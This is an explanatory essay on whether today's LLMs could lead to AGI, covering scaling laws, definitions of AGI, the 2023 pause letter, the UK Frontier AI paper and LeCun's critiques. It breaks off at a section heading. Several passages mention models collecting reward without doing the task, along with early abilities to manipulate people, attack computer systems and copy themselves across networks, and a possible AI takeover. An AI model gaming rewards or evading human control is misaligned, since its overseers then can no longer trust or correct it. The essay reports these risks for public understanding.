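# Could today's generative AI contribute to artificial general intelligence and its dangers?

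## The question and the terms it uses

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) learns patterns from large datasets and uses them to produce text, code, images or other content. Its best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public in November 2022. Most such chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. On most accounts, it does not exist yet. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued about whether generative models are helping to bring AGI about. The worry is that these models, whether or not they are harmful themselves, may lead to a general system that could do far greater damage.

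### From predicting text to acting

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, described how companies were building LLMs at the time. In the first stage, pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. This penalty is about 0.7 if the probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which a large model has hundreds of billions, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. The predictions start out random, but by the end the model is much better than a person at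 guessing the next word of an arbitrary document.

To predict well how a proof continues or which line of code comes next, a model has to learn some mathematics and programming. In 2023, most of an LLM's core abilities came from this stage of training, though how much of that was reasoning and how much was memory plus rules of thumb was already disputed. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, curated datasets so that it follows instructions.

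Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which means training by reward for success. The developer sets tasks with checkable results, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model tries each task many times, and the training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Because this goes beyond imitating text, the model can find methods that appear in none of its training documents, as well as ways to collect the reward without doing the task.

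A bare model answers a request with text and stops. To turn it into an agent, programmers wrap it in software called a harness, which the British officials called a scaffold. The harness prompts the model for a plan, passes each step to a tool such as a web browser, feeds the result back as new text and prompts for the next step, without changing the model. The model's output can now edit files or send messages. The agents of 2023, the most publicised of which was AutoGPT, often got stuck in loops and could not correct their own mistakes. Still, "next-word predictor" describes only how such a system began, and an argument about the limits of text prediction does not automatically apply to an agent that has tools and has been trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning.

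### What would count as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ widely in what they require. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) takes the loosest one in common use from earlier literature: advanced capabilities across a wide range of cognitive tasks. One could argue that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, already met it. The UK government's more demanding definition requires highly autonomous agents that do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts, though a system could meet it while failing at nearly half of the economy's work. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) sets the bar at a system "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". The researcher C. Z. Cremer, whose definition of "high-level machine intelligence" Baum quotes, requires unaided machines that do every task "better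 and more cheaply than human workers", which adds a condition on price and, read literally, includes manual work such as plumbing.

So a forecast or announcement of AGI means little until readers know how many tasks count, whether these include physical ones, and which humans the machine has to beat. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said the model marked the start of the "AGI era". Readers can accept that claim under the loose definition but not under Cremer's.

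*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, whereas AGI is roughly at the level of a human. Much of the fear that people express about AGI is fear of the superintelligence that might follow it. Baum avoided both terms, arguing that a catastrophe depends on particular abilities, such as strategy and hacking, and could happen before AI reaches either level.

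### How the question arose

The idea that machines might surpass human intelligence is much older than ChatGPT. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Both were writing about hypothetical systems. According to Baum, LLMs were arguably the first real AI systems to make people worry about a takeover.

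The worry became public within weeks of GPT-4's release. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories, more than a thousand at first and eventually over 30,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI itself had written, in a statement on AGI, that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems. The signatories replied that this point had come.

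The letter raised fears about things already in view, such as propaganda and lost jobs, and about what the Future of Life Institute described as an "out-of-control race" among laboratories to build minds that their creators could not understand or control. The proposed remedy suggests that fears about future systems weighed most. A pause on training would leave every existing product on the market, as the Institute confirmed in its answers to critics, so it would affect only what came after GPT-4, not the harm GPT-4 itself might do. Journalists also understood the letter that way. Fortune (2023) reported that some people feared such systems were a step towards AI that might exceed human intelligence, and Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, listed among the letter's concerns that existing models could be paving the way for superintelligent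 ones. The Institute said it was working on the assumption that AGI is possible and closer than many had expected, and it granted that the assumption might be wrong.

Later in the year the UK government took up the same idea in *Frontier AI*. Baum read the paper as treating current LLMs as a possible "precursor" of systems that could cause a takeover catastrophe, in which AI seizes control of the world with disastrous results. That reading is fair, though the paper is more guarded than "precursor" suggests. It reports that AI systems showed "early signs" of abilities that could one day reduce human control: manipulating people, attacking computer systems, and copying and adapting themselves across networks. None of these abilities was yet strong enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control, and no system could yet copy and adapt itself across networks, although agents managed some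 of the component tasks. The paper also notes that some experts doubted that current abilities were leading towards fully general AI, while others thought that general agents would be easy to control if they ever existed.

### Two links

Those doubts concern different parts of the question: whether today's models contribute to AGI, and whether an AGI reached with their help would be destructive. The worry is justified only if the answer to both is yes. For illustration, a person who gives the contribution a probability of one half, and gives disaster one chance in ten if the contribution is real, should put the probability of both at one in twenty. The second probability is conditional on the first because an AGI built partly from language models could be more or less dangerous than one of some other design. Baum cites work by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on using LLMs to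 design AI systems that avoid a takeover.

Someone can believe that today's models could lead to AGI without believing that AGI would lead to disaster, or the reverse. They might expect today's models to keep improving until they amount to AGI, but also expect AGI to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt. Genewein and colleagues regard both as open possibilities. The reverse combination has a longer history, since Good and Bostrom were worried about advanced AI before LLMs existed. Someone who shares Bostrom's worry but thinks that deep learning, the technique underneath LLMs, has hit fundamental limits will fear AGI but not expect LLMs to lead to it. In 2024, Baum leaned towards that doubt about deep learning, without being sure of it.

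Survey data also provide slight evidence of the split. Bove cited a Stanford University survey from April 2023 in which about 57% of AI and computer science researchers said that research was moving quickly towards AGI, while 36% said that handing important decisions to advanced AI could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with the claim about progress but did not endorse the one about catastrophe. Some of those may have been unsure.

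### Routes from generative models to AGI

Generative models could lead to AGI by a direct route or by three indirect ones:

- On the direct route, developers extend and improve generative models until the models themselves are AGI.
- As a component, a generative model does part of the work inside a larger system whose other parts supply what it lacks, much as Meta's researchers joined a language model to planning algorithms to play the negotiation game Diplomacy.
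- As a research tool, generative models write code, produce training data or suggest ideas for the people who build AGI, whose design may owe nothing to them.
- As a spur to investment and competition, they bring in the money and provoke the rivalry that pay for the chips, data centres and researchers an AGI project needs.

Showing that no LLM will ever be AGI would leave much of the question unanswered, because generative AI could still contribute to AGI indirectly.

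Generative AI could also delay AGI. A successful technology absorbs money, computing power and talented people, which may leave too little for a better idea.

### What "contribute" can mean

People also use "contribute" in different senses, which explains some of their disagreements. The strongest sense is necessity, meaning that AGI could not arrive without generative models. This is very hard to establish because it requires ruling out every other way AGI might have come about. A weaker sense is acceleration, meaning that AGI would have come anyway but generative models bring it sooner. A third sense is ancestry, meaning that the design of the eventual AGI descends from theirs, as a modern airliner's design descends from that of early aeroplanes.

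A technology can contribute in one of these senses without contributing in the others. Video games accelerated deep learning because players' spending funded years of improvements in graphics chips, which happened to suit neural networks, but video games are not an ancestor of GPT-4. If a descendant of today's LLMs became AGI in 2040, and a rival design would have got there in 2035 had the LLM boom not taken its funding, then LLMs would be ancestors of AGI even though they had delayed it by five years and were not necessary for it.

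Which sense of "contribute" matters depends on the decision being made. Stopping generative models would prevent AGI altogether only if AGI can't be built without them (necessity). The campaign for a pause needed only the claim that these models make AGI arrive sooner (acceleration), because otherwise slowing them wouldn't delay it. For safety researchers, the interesting question is whether a later system will be built along similar lines to today's LLMs (ancestry), because what they learn about the insides of an LLM is then most likely to carry over.

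### Which models are "near-term"

In the spring of 2023, "current or near-term models" meant GPT-4 and its immediate successors. The pause letter set a fixed threshold at GPT-4. The UK government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so its threshold moves whenever a laboratory makes a large enough advance.

In late November 2026, "today's generative AI" means a group of models only weeks old. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, the version open to everyone, has stronger safeguards. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on 16 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. The newsletter writer thezvi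 reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum setting and ties with its rivals at 62 one setting lower. These rankings are unlikely to last; the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 over the year.

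The pace is partly due to several trends that multiply together. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make each unit of computing about three times as effective. Together these multiply what they call "effective compute" by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rounded rate, effective compute would have grown more than four thousandfold in the three years and eight months from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a rough figure for the field as a whole, and all three inputs are uncertain.

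Old claims about what "LLMs" can do therefore need a date. In 2024 Baum wrote that planning was a major weakness of the models of the time. In one of his examples, GPT-4 failed to write a sentence that still makes sense with its words in reverse order, even after a hint about which pattern to use. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out so that a computer can check every step. This is a company's account of its own product, and formalising a proof is a different sort of task from solving a word puzzle. But anyone who still claims that current models cannot plan needs to retest the claim on them.

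## The case that generative models will grow into general intelligence

People who expect generative models to develop directly into AGI usually argue in four steps. First, training a model to predict text pushes it to learn about whatever the text describes. Second, its predictions improve by forecastable amounts as models and datasets grow. Third, training by reward adds problem-solving ability. Fourth, tools and memory let the model carry out long pieces of work instead of only giving single answers. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) set out most of this case as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, and gave both good arguments.

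### From prediction to understanding

A program predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* will do better if it understands how evolution works at the level of genes, and one continuing a short story will do better if it has some grasp of the characters' psychology. Memorization alone would not be enough, because a model has too little room to store all its training text. DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla, for example, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Proponents add that models trained on computer code become better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that they learn something common to both.

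The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network to predict the next move from written lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. They could still work out where the pieces were partway through a game from the network's internal state. This is good evidence that learning to predict text can produce a model of what the text describes. But a list of Othello moves determines the position of every piece, while a written description of a kitchen leaves out most of what is in it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the physical world a model can recover from text.

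The sceptic answers that the intelligence lies in the training process and the model is only its product. On this view, Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and someone who has merely learned relativity is not more intelligent than Plato for knowing it. The objection has some force against models whose internal numbers developers freeze after training, because these models can use what they learned but do not keep learning from their work. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the ingredients that researchers are now trying to add.

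### How error falls with size and data

The second step rests on measurement. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. The models ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers described the final error with a short formula:

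$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- L is the average pre-training penalty per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the penalty that even a perfect predictor would pay, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^a is the extra penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra penalty for limited training data. Researchers estimate A, B, a and b from experiments; a larger a or b means that the extra penalty shrinks faster.

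The constants in the original paper were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that the paper had rounded one exponent too coarsely. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With those constants, the formula gives the following results for Chinchilla and for larger models:

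| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Size term | Data term | Penalty (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times the size, same data | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.9290 |
| Unlimited size, same data | unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.0752 | 1.8924 |
| Ten times the size and the data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

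Multiplying both size and data by ten lowers the penalty by 0.088, or about 4%. The probability the model gives the correct token, as a geometric average, rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and a perfect predictor would reach 16.2%. That is more than half of what extra size and data could ever gain on this measure, though it may seem small for a hundred times the computing. The more precise constants behind the original paper give a drop of about 0.11 for the same step, so the later decimal places are not reliable.

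Size and data have to grow together. A model of unlimited size trained on Chinchilla's data would still do slightly worse than one with ten times Chinchilla's size and data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed total, C, the number of tokens per parameter that minimizes L is proportional to C^((a−b)/(a+b)). As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, a and b are nearly equal, so the exponent is close to zero and the best ratio stays at about 20 as C changes. Earlier developers had made their models too large and trained them on too little data. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, used the same amount of computing and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

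The rule dates from 2022, and developers have since moved away from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 to one is best only for minimizing error on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use prefers a smaller model that is cheaper to run, so it trains that model on far more tokens than the rule recommends. The formula also becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated, and the 700-billion-parameter example is far outside the original experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing widened between the small training runs used to fit it and the large runs to be predicted. The formula also has no term for reinforcement learning. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often consist of reinforcement learning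 on artificial tasks, have begun over the past year to use as much computing as pre-training, or more.

### Training by reward, and longer work

Reinforcement learning depends on pre-training because it can only reward successes that occur. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 tries on average, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success for training to strengthen. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, that chance is about 0.01%. Patel's believer expects pre-training to bring a model up to one success in 100 on, say, a 500-line programming task. Reinforcement learning would then raise that to ten in 100 and later to 90, at which point the developer would set tasks of 1,000 lines. This process need not stop at the human level, because a program that works earns the reward even if no person could have written it.

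In 2023 sceptics could argue that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities rather than bringing out existing ones. That argument looks weaker now that laboratories devote so much of their computing to reinforcement learning, although this shows only that the method is useful. But if a skill used to appear once in 100 tries and now appears nine times in ten, whether it is new or was latent matters little to people who use the model or worry about its dangers.

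The last step needs no further training. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many candidate answers and search among them, so developers can get better results by using more computing power when the model runs. Retrieval systems fetch documents and notes that the model could not otherwise keep in its context. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that progress was no longer just about the model but also about the harness. He also explained why OpenAI was concentrating on text models, describing a physicist who gave one of them a problem he had been working on for some time and had a solution 12 hours later. This story and Anthropic's 30-hour formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem are both companies' accounts of their own products, but they are examples of the long, unbroken work that the argument requires.

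### What lower error leaves open

Models already beat people at predicting the next token, but hardly anyone wants that ability for its own sake. The main gap in the argument is that the formula gives only the average penalty for prediction errors, not which abilities a model will gain as that penalty falls. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the step that decides whether a proof or plan succeeds, and a model raises the probability it gives the right step from one in 100 to one in two. The model would become far more useful, yet its average penalty would fall by only 0.0004, less than half a percent of the drop in the worked example. Slightly better guesses about the wording of product descriptions could lower it by just as much.

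Believers reply that models' scores on broad sets of tests rose as the models grew, and that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing. Patel's believer doubts that deep learning would hit a hard ceiling exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning when models had already mastered common sense. The sceptic objects that many of the tests reward memory. For example, a widely used multiple-choice exam includes a question about who was president when Bill Clinton was born.

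Genewein and colleagues leave open whether more scale brings new kinds of ability. They note that some apparently sudden gains may be artefacts of scoring. For example, if a task has ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right half the time will score 0.1%. At 80% per step it will score 11%, and at 95% it will score 60%. The underlying skill has improved steadily, but the published score appears to jump. This gives some support to the case for general intelligence, which depends on continuous progress, but it doesn't help much in predicting which ability will appear next.

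Patel thinks a model whose error reached the floor, E, would be intelligent enough to automate most mental work. That is plausible, since continuing experts' arguments as well as possible presumably takes something like expertise. But halving the distance to the floor takes about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the data, and therefore about 49 times the computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so each halving would take nearly three years without better algorithms.

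### Data, computing power and money

Patel's sceptic thought data would run out first. By his rough extrapolation, a model able to write a convincing scientific paper would need 10^35 training operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need nearly 600 quadrillion tokens, about 400,000 times what Chinchilla was trained on. He reckoned the world had 100,000 times too little data, and he expected developers to run out of high-quality text in 2024.

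Neither figure has held up well. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year, they are still less than 100 times larger than in 2023. Yet Genewein and colleagues also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this, and a manuscript is not necessarily a good paper. Even so, the sceptic's extrapolation, which was based on what prediction alone would need, implied that such output should still have been far out of reach.

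The main proposal for getting past the shortage is to have models produce their own training data. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models simply trained over and over on their own output stop improving and may even degenerate. The more promising method is to spend extra computing on improving the output first. The developer has the model generate many attempts, uses search or checking to find the best, and trains the next model on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in a similar way. Its network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations improved on them, and the network learned from the improved moves.

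A loop of this kind needs a reliable way to judge results. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a computer can check a formal proof. Elsewhere, proponents hope that models will be better at assessing reasoning than at producing it, as many people are. But Genewein and colleagues count evaluation among the unsolved bottlenecks, because nobody knows how to produce plentiful, trustworthy feedback on general intelligence, especially above the human level. For programming and mathematics, synthetic data is therefore a good answer to the shortage of text, but it is still mostly a hope in fields like diplomacy, where it may take years to learn whether a judgement was right.

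Money is a limit too. The believer calculated that the world could afford a model 10,000 times the scale of GPT-4 for less than 1% of its annual output. But at the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a hardware budget of $1 billion would reach about $9.5 trillion in ten years, which is hard to imagine unless AI earns much of it back. Brockman said OpenAI was already short of computing power. It had shut down its video generator to concentrate on text models, and it still lacked enough for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

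If spending stopped growing, progress by the direct route would slow but could continue. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of running a given AI system at least fourfold a year, if both kept improving. They also warn that research may get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Patel, after writing both sides of the argument, gave a 70% probability to reaching AGI by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware, and 30% to the sceptic being right about LLMs and anything resembling them.

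### Who holds the view

Brockman makes this case most plainly. In his interview with Kantrowitz, he said that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI". He also accepted that the company might miss something by betting on one line of research. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he suggested that people might come to see that model as the moment AGI was created. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. This makes their announcements hard to assess. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, also observes that the term's meaning has shifted since the days when it appeared only in technical papers.

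Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is more guarded about today's models, but his forecasts for AGI have shortened quickly. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He still thinks researchers must first solve continual learning, memory and inconsistent reasoning.

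Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work for him, report a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe of pre-training, fine-tuning, and more computing and tools at the time of use is insufficient for AGI. They expect the missing pieces to come at least partly from what they call evolutions of the current paradigm, such as longer memory and continual learning, which they distinguish from wholly new designs. So laboratories mostly claim that generative models can be extended into AGI, and hardly anyone there seems to think that size alone will be enough. This claim is more believable but harder to disprove, because if every repair counts as an evolution of the same paradigm, almost any AGI would confirm it. A fair test would be how much of the eventual system still consists of a large network pre-trained on human data.

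Most of these people have a commercial stake in the answer. OpenAI sells models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and DeepMind belongs to Google. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public. But laboratory staff see results that they do not publish, and Patel assumed that whatever he could not see would shorten his forecast. Companies mention AGI less in their legal filings than their executives do in interviews. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* describes a count by the investment firm The Motley Fool, in which 437 of 515 large American companies mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta used terms such as AGI or superintelligence. Across all types of filing since 2023, 14 companies presented AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk.

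Some academics think that generative models have already become generally intelligent. In February 2026, seven months before OpenAI released Astra, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as arguing that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" when compared fairly, without bias towards human ways of thinking. Johnson, writing for the University of California, connects their case with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a written conversation. Genewein and colleagues disagree, even though they require only the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. They think current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

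If Chen and colleagues are right, generative models are already AGI. AGI in their sense would then have existed since at least February 2026 without causing the catastrophe that people feared, so that fear would have to be about the more capable systems that might come next.

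## The case that generative models are a dead end

The best-known opponent of the direct route is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning. In February 2026 he told a summit in Delhi that LLMs were a dead end on the way to AGI, as Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reported. He has a stake in being right, because in late 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs to develop a rival design. The company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). But LeCun was already making this case in 2023, when Meta was building its own LLMs, so his opinion probably led him to found the company.

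### Text and eyesight

LeCun's simplest argument compares the data used to train an LLM with the data a young child takes in through sight. According to 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), which reports on one of his interviews, a typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, and 20 to 30 trillion tokens would be almost all the text on the public internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerves at 2 megabytes a second.

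$$\text{Text: } (20 \text{ to } 30) \times 10^{12} \times 3 \approx 0.6 \text{ to } 0.9 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

$$\text{Child: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

A small child has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as there are in the text used to train the largest models, which would take a person thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He added in Delhi that people upload about as much video to YouTube every 30 minutes as the child has seen.

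The inputs are uncertain enough that the child could be either far ahead of the model or well behind it, depending on the assumptions. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version that put the child 50 times ahead, because it assumed that the optic nerves carry ten times as much data per second and counted less text. Published estimates of that rate range from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, which would give the child 7 to 72 trillion bytes.

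A bigger problem is that bytes do not measure information. At LeCun's rate, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing from the second half. LeCun answers, according to Le's notes, that redundancy helps a system that learns by prediction, because it can predict one part of its input from another only if the two are related. He is right, since pure noise has no redundancy and a system can learn nothing from it. But that also means we can't tell from byte counts how much there is to learn from either source.

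People who are blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument. They get little or nothing through the optic nerves and still grow up with full human intelligence, so the visual data can't be necessary. Blind children still hear, touch, move about and find out what happens when they push things, so their example doesn't show that text would be enough, but it does suggest that acting on the world matters more than the volume of data. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large society of AI researchers, comes close to this view in the robotics chapter of its 2025 report, which argues that a system cannot learn how to act by passively watching video, any more than by reading.

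LLMs compare less favorably with children when the data each learns from is measured in words rather than bytes. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had over 300,000 times as much language. Nobody knows how much of this gap comes from the child's senses, from structure that evolution built into the brain, or from a better way of learning. LLMs are clearly inefficient learners, but that makes them a dead end only if the data runs out before they reach AGI.

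### World models

LeCun wants to replace LLMs with systems built around a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the present situation and a possible action. Such a system tries out many actions inside the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. LeCun said in Delhi that agents cannot exist without this ability and that LLMs lack it. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* gives the example of driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours, while an agent that learns by trial and error in simulation needs millions of miles. The teenager also has some sixteen years of earlier experience, so the fair comparison would be with a system that had already trained on something else. LeCun would agree, since he thinks this earlier experience gives the teenager a world model.

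Yann LeCun also thinks generative training is the wrong way to build a model of the physical world. He says it works for language because language is discrete, but fails for continuous, noisy data. An LLM can give a probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has about 10^3,010 possible versions, far too many to list. Most of the detail in a real scene, such as how each leaf moves in the wind, is also both unpredictable and useless. LeCun's preferred design, V-JEPA, learns from video and spatial data, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026). It turns a stretch of video into a compact summary and learns to predict the summary of a missing part instead of its pixels, so it can keep the fact that a car is braking and leave out how the leaves move.

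This is a sensible idea, and others want something like it too. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, whose employer sells LLMs, has argued that they lack the creative leaps of human genius and that AI systems need to run physical simulations before they derive formulas or write code. But generative video has not failed as badly as LeCun's argument implies. Video generators only have to produce one plausible continuation at a time, not list them all. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame while a user moves around in it. It is an open question whether such a model has learned physics or only how physical events look.

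Some agents can also manage with little prediction. A coding agent can change a program, run it, read the error message and undo the change. Prediction matters much more where mistakes can't be undone, as in surgery or driving, and LeCun's case is strongest there. His own alternative is still unproven. In June 2026 he said human-level results were "not going to happen next year".

### Errors that accumulate

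LeCun's second argument is about the way LLMs write. PPC Land quotes the formula from a slide he showed at New York University. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the errors are independent, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With one fatal error per thousand tokens (e = 0.001), an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 36.8% chance of being correct. At 10,000 tokens, the chance is 0.0045%. On his slide, LeCun called this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a thread reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he granted that training can reduce e but said it can't eliminate the problem.

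However, models only need to write answers of finite length, and lowering the error rate e lets them write longer answers reliably. The length at which an answer has an even chance of being correct is about 0.69/e, so cutting e to a tenth lets a model write ten times as much at the same reliability.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. One error can make others more likely, so a model's output can get worse faster than the formula predicts. For example, an early version of ChatGPT analysing a chess game might write that a player had captured the queen when nobody had, then continue as if the capture had happened until its analysis stopped making sense.

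A model can be much more likely to stay on course if it can recover from errors. Suppose that at each token, a model that is on course has a chance e of going wrong, and one that has gone wrong has a chance r, say 1%, of getting back on course. Over a long output, the probability that the model is on course settles at r/(r + e).

| Error rate (e) | Tokens (n) | On course if errors are permanent | On course with a 1% chance of recovery per token |
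|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.9% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.0045% | 90.9% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |

The recovery rate here is invented, but it shows how much LeCun's conclusion depends on the assumption that errors are permanent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, makes the same point about models that work with a verifier, a program that checks their output. He argues that the algebra is correct, but that it is an open question whether real systems of this kind behave as the formula predicts. With a verifier, the model could write the 10,000 tokens in ten blocks of 1,000, retrying each block until it passes. At a 36.8% chance of success per attempt, a block would take 2.7 attempts on average, so the whole job would take about 27,000 tokens. Without the checks, one correct answer would take about 22,000 complete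 attempts on average, or over 200 million tokens.

Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was work of this kind. LeCun's objection applies more strongly to tasks that have no verifier, such as writing an essay on foreign policy. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed, because the context leaves part of the right answer undetermined. More context removes some of that uncertainty, and the rest comes from ambiguity in the task. Writing token by token lowers the ceiling further, at a rate that depends on how the tokens are related. LeCun's formula leaves out that relationship. But such a ceiling would limit LeCun's systems too.

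One redesign that LeCun favours is the energy-based model, which gives a whole candidate answer a single score and searches for an answer that scores well, instead of committing to one token at a time. Turning these scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. An LLM needs only a small sum over its vocabulary at each step. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) treats accumulating errors as the hidden downside of saving this computation, but warns that nearly every proposed alternative moves the larger sum elsewhere instead of eliminating it.

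### Models that stop learning

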